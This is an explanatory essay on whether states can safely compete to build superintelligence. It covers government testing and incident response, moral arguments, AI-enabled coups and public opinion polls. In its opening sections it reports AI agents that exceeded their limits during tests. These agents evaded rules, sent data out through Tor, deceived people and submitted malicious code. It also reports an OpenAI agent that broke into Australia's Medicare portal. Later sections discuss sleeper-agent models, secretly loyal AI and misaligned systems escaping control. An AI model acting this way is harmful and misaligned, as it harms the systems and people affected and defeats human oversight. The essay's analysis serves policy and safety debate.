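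UK AISI attributes this partly to the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, to a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the rules. But agents behaved the same way in some runs with the correct prompt. The testers also had not told agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need those instructions.

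The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when a general security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly". The institute did act quickly after the alarm, but it had missed the activity for three days. UK AISI admits that it had no system for watching the tests as they ran and had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. The malicious code failed because a human maintainer rejected it, and in several cases the margin was narrow.

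The investigation found no real harm, and UK AISI cannot say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test. Even so, the incident reduced Britain's ability to evaluate new models. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests and was not ready to resume most of its work until the start of October. OpenAI began releasing Astra during that gap. UK AISI did test Astra in simulations, but Britain has no power to delay a launch until it can run the full set of tests.

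The incident also shows that capable public servants can make the same mistake as the companies, which had similar accidents that summer. To its credit, UK AISI published its account in early August, about a week after the alarm.

### The European Union has the law but few testers

In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Commission can also restrict access to a model or fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market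 access* (2026). For Google's parent company, which had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, the fine could reach $10.5 billion.

In simulations by Han and colleagues, fines that were small compared with the prize for winning did little to make racers careful. A developer that expected to dominate the world economy might well pay a $10 billion fine. Losing access to hundreds of millions of European customers would be a more serious threat, especially to a company that needs their money to pay for its next model.

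Finding people to use these powers is difficult. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, the AI researcher Théophile Touzet gives about the same number, out of roughly 145 people in the whole office. The article says the job will probably take more than 150. Fixed EU salaries make it hard to recruit people whom AI companies also want. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, but UK AISI, which has no power to fine anyone, has almost three times as many technical staff as the evaluation unit has people.

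The AI Office sent its first formal questions within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

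The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents because it thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews account relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The article adds that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act mainly governs models on the European market and exempts much of the research and testing that comes before a release, and the Chinese rules have a similar gap. Yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a developer in a race is likely to use its most powerful models internally long before it sells them.

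Politics may also limit enforcement. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business. The Commission has about 36 people for this work, so it will have to neglect some risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned it against devoting all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control just because those dangers make headlines.

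The EU also wants to build large computing centres. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", public-private centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, the number xAI had at one site in 2024. Jupiter, a European supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. These machines can train useful models and give researchers experience, but they would not put Europe level with the American companies. Europe's strongest position in the industry is probably ASML, since no country can yet make the best chips without the company's machines.

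### Sovereign models and shared tests

Several smaller states have paid for national AI models, usually to serve their own languages or to depend less on foreign suppliers. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, which they trained on a public supercomputer. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models and planned to eliminate the weaker teams until two remained. Singapore developed SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages, but based a version released in late 2025 on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

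None of these programmes makes a country a contender to build superintelligence. The United Arab Emirates comes closest in money and electricity, with a planned five-gigawatt computing campus, but it relies on American companies and on chips that the US government must license. A national model can still help with safety, because some of the people who build it may later be able to judge what a foreign developer tells their government.

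Some researchers have suggested a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. CERN's budget is well under $2 billion a year, so an AI laboratory with a similar budget could study frontier models but could not afford to compete with their developers.

Joint testing is more realistic. In an exercise published by an international network of institutes in July 2025, Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led work on cybersecurity. Singapore's part covered nine languages, which a small institute could not easily have managed alone. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test AI agents rather than rank models. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share their research on evaluations. Such cooperation gives smaller states better methods, but they still need a developer's permission to try them on an unreleased model.

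### The Medicare breach

A 2026 breach in Australia showed how little a government may know about an AI incident on its own computers. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a government health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official messages.

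OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. They began to verify it only after the weekend, on 14 September. They confirmed the weakness the next day and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September.

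That was 92 days after the breach. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and nine inside the Australian government. Auditors had found Services Australia's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective" in 2024, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024), so the agency's delay is not surprising. But even a perfectly organised agency would have saved at most about a week.

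The government might never have noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He apologised for the delay and said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records. By then the company had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents.

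Democracies can also be slow to disclose bad news. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A senator's request later forced the government to release its messages, which is why outsiders can measure the delay. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that in November the government published all 18 recommendations from its own review and accepted them, but withheld the findings.

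Australia plans to require AI companies to report incidents quickly and let outsiders evaluate their models, and to create a regulator to enforce these rules. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that agencies must also check their systems by March 2027 for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. The government does not expect to introduce the law until 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that, until the law passes, it is largely up to them whether to tell Australia about a breach.

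### What readiness indices measure

Published indexes may mislead a government that wants to know how prepared it is. The 2024 edition of the best-known index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, rated how ready 188 governments were to use AI in public services. It combined 40 indicators of government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure, such as whether the country had an AI strategy, good online services and enough technical graduates. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers similar ground for 174 economies, because it is meant to show which are likely to benefit from AI.

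These measures are reasonable, but they have little to do with frontier risk. Oxford Insights ranked Singapore second in the world and put China outside the top ten, although only the United States has stronger AI developers than China. It also placed Australia in the top 20 less than two years before the Medicare breach. Good digital services can even increase a country's exposure, since an agent might break into any public portal.

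The Oxford index takes account of cybersecurity, but it doesn't assess whether officials can test a model before release, who may order a shutdown, or how many days a warning takes to reach the head of government. A state could measure that delay by emailing a test warning.

The four tests give a more useful comparison. The entries below are judgements based on the position in December 2026.

| | Build or direct | Evaluate | Secure | Respond |
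|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading companies own the chips and employ the experts | Skilled but small office with voluntary access | Strong intelligence agencies, but private sites hold the weights | New coordinating bodies, incomplete plans |
| China | Strong developers short of chips, which the state can direct | Compulsory tests mostly about content; frontier tests mostly research | Can guard secret work, but many of its best models are public | Can stop companies fast, but may hear of danger late |
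| Britain | Cannot build at the frontier | Strongest public testing institute, with voluntary access | Experienced cyber agency; July incident exposed weak controls on tests | New unit for rogue agents funded in October 2026 |
| European Union | Public computing centres planned, well behind American companies | Strong legal powers and about 36 evaluators | Can question developers about security; holds few frontier weights | Can restrict models and fine developers; reach over unreleased models disputed |
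| Smaller states | National models for local needs | Shared methods and joint tests | Depend on allies and foreign companies | Australia relied on OpenAI's email; reporting law planned for 2027 |

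## Whether states are morally fit to race

Money and better recruitment could close some of the gaps in what governments can do. But even a government that could build, test and guard advanced AI would need a good reason to expose the rest of the world to it, and a way to stop its leaders from abusing it.

### Endangering people who have no vote

Supporters of racing can appeal to self-defence. A government owes its citizens protection, so it may take some risks, even risks to bystanders, to stop a hostile state from gaining the power to dominate them when that threat is imminent. Few people would expect a country under attack to ask its neighbours' permission before shooting down a bomber that might crash on their territory.

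But self-defence justifies endangering bystanders only if the threat is real, nothing safer would work, and the danger to them is proportionate. These conditions are hard to meet in a race to superintelligence. China has not made superintelligence a public goal, so the threat is uncertain, and the US and Chinese governments have barely begun to explore joint limits. The bystanders also include nearly everyone on Earth. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so about 96 percent of the people an American project might kill cannot vote in the US. Chinese citizens could not vote out their own government's project either.

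A 10 percent chance of killing everyone means about 800 million expected deaths, some 34 million of them American. A state's duty to protect its citizens therefore also counts against racing, unless racing saves them from something comparably bad. People in other countries can also object to being put at risk. A government may build hospitals for its own people first, but it may not save them money by letting poisonous fumes drift over the border. An arbitration tribunal ruled much the same in 1941, after a Canadian smelter damaged crops in Washington State.

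Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb faced this problem. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. He thought even Nazi rule would be better than the end of humanity. Hans Bethe, who did the calculations, insisted there had never been any such danger. Still, a 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times the limit Compton gave.

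A defender of racing could answer that governments routinely impose risks on people without asking them, for example by allowing cars and chemical plants. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks such risks are acceptable when they are part of a fair system that benefits the people exposed. Pedestrians accept some danger from other people's cars and get ambulances and deliveries in return. To meet this standard, a racing state would have to share the benefits of superintelligence with the countries it endangered. A promise to share them later would not help if the AI escaped control, because there might be nobody left to compensate.

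Later generations cannot consent to a race, and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that human extinction would be far worse than the death of 99 percent of humanity because it would prevent those generations from existing. Some philosophers reply that people who never exist cannot be harmed, though extinction would still kill the eight billion people alive now. Delaying advanced AI could also harm living people, since someone with an incurable disease might die because a cure arrived five years late, while people born in 2200 would hardly notice the delay. The strongest argument for racing on behalf of later generations is that they would suffer if a dictatorship with superintelligence became permanent.

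So far, voters have had little say, even in the leading countries. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* says that a handful of chief executives decided on everyone's behalf that AGI should exist. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Vox that power is already so concentrated that people have no way to collectively suggest that nobody should pursue AGI.

### Whether it matters who wins

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that America should win the race. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to preserve societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes. This argument is more careful than the slogan that the free world must prevail, because it doesn't depend on American values being correct.

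Past dictators had to worry about coups and popular revolts, and none of their regimes proved permanent. A dictator with superintelligence could have robot soldiers and police that always obeyed, and AI systems that checked every citizen for disloyalty with nearly perfect lie detection. The dictator's mistakes might then last forever. Aschenbrenner points to the Chinese Communist Party's record, including the detention of about a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and mass surveillance. He admits he does not know what the Party would do with superintelligence, but thinks it would be reckless to rely on its restraint.

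He also expects the winner to be able to impose its will abroad. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". The superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s but kept thousands of weapons each, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. Cheating on an AI treaty could bring dominance, if a few months' lead is enough to secure it. He therefore wants the United States to make sure it wins the race and then offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology, and in return the United States would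 share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

This deal weakens his moral case, because it would leave the Party in charge of 1.4 billion people. It would also require China to trust a country that no longer had to keep its word. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and if Washington cares about safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

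Their objection that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home is harder to answer, because Aschenbrenner's own argument supports it. If obedient robots would free a Chinese leader from the fear of a coup, they would do the same for an American president. Constitutional limits have always depended partly on officials and soldiers who could refuse an order. Aschenbrenner recognises the "terrible temptation" and hopes that Americans will follow the wisdom of their constitution's framers.

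If a misaligned system escapes control, no country's values prevail. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared such a system to someone who doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam.

This example uses invented numbers to show how these considerations interact. Suppose that without a race, each country is equally likely to develop advanced AI first, and the risk of losing control of it is 10 percent. If the United States races, its chance of being first rises to 70 percent, but the risk of losing control rises to 30 percent.

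| Outcome | No race | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| American victory, system under control | 45% | 49% |
| Chinese victory, system under control | 45% | 21% |
| Nobody in control | 10% | 30% |

Racing adds four percentage points to the chance of a real American victory and triples the chance of catastrophe. Someone who scores an American victory as 1 and a catastrophe as 0 should prefer racing only if they score a Chinese victory below about 0.17. A person who expects permanent totalitarian rule might well score it that low or lower. But if the haste and secrecy of the race created a one in five chance that the American project would also end in dictatorship, the chance of a free American victory would fall to 39 percent. That is lower than the chance without a race, so on these numbers racing would be worse even for someone who considered a Chinese victory as bad as a catastrophe.

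### How a few people could take power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how AI that surpasses the best human experts could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

One danger is a workforce that obeys a single leader. Forethought imagines a military that buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. In some circumstances, the robots would then carry out an illegal order that helped him seize power.

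AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell AI engineers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems would build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which an army might later buy. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their real goal until they can act on it.

A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves, perhaps claiming that security requires it, and use them to design weapons, hack military robots or plan a political takeover. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

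When Forethought published this work in April 2025, all of these routes required far more capable AI than existed. OpenAI's Astra has since shown that at least the hacking skills may arrive quickly. A race would make each route easier by giving armies a reason to deploy systems before anyone had examined them properly. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh adds that a government racing China could more easily claim that it needed exclusive access to the best models and that transparency would slow it down.

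A coup by humans might also end in a loss of control. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use other humans to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

Marsh and Forethought disagree about who is most likely to attempt a coup. Marsh considers the United States fairly resistant to coups and worries mostly about company leaders acting in secret, so he wants more AI expertise in government. He acknowledges that this expertise could also help a president take control of the industry. Forethought also counts heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters. It worries about autocracies too, but it designed its remedies for democracies. In China, where one party already controls the army, courts and press, a leader might use AI to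 end his dependence on the rest of the party.

### One Western project or several

A single national project would have practical advantages, such as better security, but these have to be weighed against the danger of concentrating power. That danger was the main reason Davidson and Hadshar leaned against a single project in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

Competing companies must sell good AI services to keep customers, which spreads power to the rest of the world. They also have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. A single project would have neither constraint. It would also be closer to the government, if only because a president can supervise one project more closely than five. Its founders could include market mechanisms and limits on its authority, but these would be matters of policy, and Forethought asks what would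 stop a hugely powerful project from ignoring them.

The best moral argument for a single project is that each separate project is another chance for someone to build a system that nobody can control. Competition can make developers careless as well as watchful. Davidson and Hadshar think that regulation could handle much of the carelessness and that companies also compete to look responsible. They worry that a project founded to beat China would be politically harder to pause when pausing mattered most.

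They also ask whether people should prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to slide into dictatorship. The answer depends heavily on where a person lives. An American might accept a somewhat greater risk from Beijing to keep a free government at home. People in Vietnam or Taiwan, who have no vote on the project, might judge differently.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might lead to a world government, a coalition of democracies should run it under a temporary arrangement. To improve the position of countries outside the coalition, the plan would give them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Joint control would prevent any one president from controlling the project, but China would still face an alliance of its rivals with AGI. It is also hard to see who could enforce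 the assurances once the alliance was dominant.

Another proposal from Forethought would involve more countries before the decisive step. When AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other nations to draft treaties. A month is very short for drafting treaties. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission spent half a year on the Baruch Plan before voting, and the plan still failed.

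### Checks on the winner

Dividing control is the most direct protection against a coup. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage one. Orders could pass through several officials or require their joint approval, possibly with a judicial veto. Armies would also buy from more than one independent developer, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems would not affect all of an army's AI.

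Another of Forethought's checks is to limit by contract what a government may do with AI. Buying from several developers can weaken this check, because a government can turn to another supplier when one insists on its limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Several suppliers can restrain a government only if their limits are similar.

Countries could also share control. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone without each other's consent. Britain gave up this veto in 1948, so a junior partner's rights may not last long after the senior partner has what it needs.

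Legislators could provide another check. Marsh proposes a Joint Select Committee on AGI, drawn from both houses of Congress and perhaps limited to two years. It would have its own expert staff and hold hearings, and it could summon company leaders and demand confidential information. He prefers a small committee because Congress as a whole moves slowly and few members know much about AGI. Its value as a check would depend heavily on who was chosen, because members who all wanted to win the race might only press the companies to go faster.

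Forethought also wants developers to publish their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. For military systems, developers would publish a redacted version and show the full text to several independent parties, including legislators from all the major parties. A specification might tell a model to refuse to help with a coup and to refuse to give its successors hidden loyalties. Outsiders could at least object to a specification that put the president above the law.

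An AI system may not follow the rules published for it, so Forethought recommends audits for hidden objectives, with access to the system's inner workings, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. The methods for finding such objectives still need research. Auditors would also have to resist senior insiders, who could order staff to remove the safeguards.

Forethought believes such measures could make the risk very low if work starts early, but accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them. The measures take time to design and would have to be in place before the systems could help with a coup. A government in a race would be tempted to put them off until it had won, when its leaders would have the least need to accept them.

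### "They will do it anyway"

Many people who dislike a race still support joining one. They argue that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, that the world will be no safer if the United States stays out, and that the United States therefore does nothing wrong by taking part.

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted what China would do once the Party "wakes up to AGI", and advised Americans to assume that it would make an all-out effort. That assumption may be prudent for guarding laboratories, but a government cannot justify racing by citing a decision that its rival has not yet made. Beijing could use the same excuse, and both governments would then race because each expected the other to.

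Pausing may also reduce the danger even if only one country does it. In Gan's simulation, a one-year pause by the leader in the race greatly reduced the global danger, even though its rival carried on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that a country that thinks a disaster would be bad enough does best to pause, even if its rival races. This argument rests on self-interest, so it does not depend on leaders caring about foreigners.

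Suppose, though, that the rival would go ahead anyway and that joining made no difference to the danger. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case, in which George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. A government's position is different, because its citizens would bear the consequences if it stayed out to avoid doing wrong. But George could at least slow the research down by taking the job, whereas a state that joins a race normally speeds it up.

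The argument also leaves out differences in how states judge the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which many parties can each act alone, so the one that most underestimates the harm decides for everyone. Suppose building superintelligence would be a disaster, and each capable state has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 19 percent with two states, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of those could compete at the frontier today.

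A government that is unusually confident about safety should therefore ask why others disagree and treat their caution as evidence. Supporters of racing may reply that the curse makes restraint pointless, since somebody careless will go ahead anyway. That argument is more convincing when dozens of countries can build superintelligence than when only two are close, because with two, each one's restraint removes a large part of the danger.

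The same logic can favour safety. Rendall and colleagues note that if one state solves alignment and shares the solution, the others are likely to adopt it. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence.

Fear of losing can lead even well-informed officials to accept terrible odds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in a warning, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, about double-digit risks of losing control of AI. They write that if several powers took such a gamble, it would amount to "global Russian roulette". The comparison is fairly exact, since one bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17 percent chance of death. If two governments each finished a system with a 15 percent risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 28 percent.

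People who said they would rather be dead than Red could at least claim to speak for themselves. An official who accepts a similar risk of death in an AI race would also be choosing for people in India and Nigeria, most of whom have no quarrel with either side.

### What people say in surveys

Opinion surveys are the closest thing to evidence of what the public would accept. The most quoted result comes from *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. It found that 64 percent of American adults think superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said never and 34 percent said only after confirmation that people could control it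 and make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's fuller analysis (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

Other surveys asked more directly about speed or China. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) report polls for news organisations. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted the poll in the Los Angeles Times article.

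| Date and sample | Subject or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2024; 1,040 Americans | A "careful controlled approach", or going as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care |
| 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only once shown to be safe and controllable |
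| 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered US voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful; about 20% rapid |
| 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults | Slowing or stopping AI, and competition with China | Most would slow it; very few would stop it; most want to develop it faster than China |
| Published October 2026; US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

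The two 64 percent results measure different things, since a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban superintelligence. Wording also affects the answers. The poll in TIME described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose, and its fast option did not mention what the United States might lose by coming second. The Fox question did mention China, and respondents still favored caution by a wide margin.

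The CBS result is the hardest to interpret because most Americans want both to slow AI down and to develop it faster than China. They could have both if China also slowed down, or if the United States had a large enough lead to slow down and stay ahead. The poll does not show which they would give up if they had to choose. In the October 2026 poll, about 80 percent called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. This suggests that human control matters more to them, but respondents rated the two aims separately and did not have to choose between them.

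Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls support. Only 5 percent of people in the 2025 survey backed the current path of fast, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, turned this into the claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. But the other 95 percent may include people who want regulation and still want to beat China, as well as people who had no opinion.

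There is little comparable evidence from other countries. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed more than 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group, and 60 percent favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans. The polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries in spring 2024 whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The question was about products people already use, so the answers do not show that the Chinese public wants superintelligence or a race. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes.

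Based on these polls, the American government has little support for claiming that the public has demanded a race whatever the consequences, and little reason to expect that people would trust it to manage one. Only 11 percent of voters in the Fox News poll thought the president should regulate AI, and opinion was otherwise split fairly evenly between technology companies, state governments and Congress.

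Even if a large majority favoured racing, that would not amount to consent to the risk. Consent to a medical operation requires that the patient understand the danger and be free to refuse, and the patient's neighbours cannot consent for them. People who answer a survey have usually heard little about the risk of racing, and answering differently would not let them avoid it. A majority of Americans could authorise their government to spend their taxes on superintelligence, but they could not accept a risk of death on behalf of people in Brazil.
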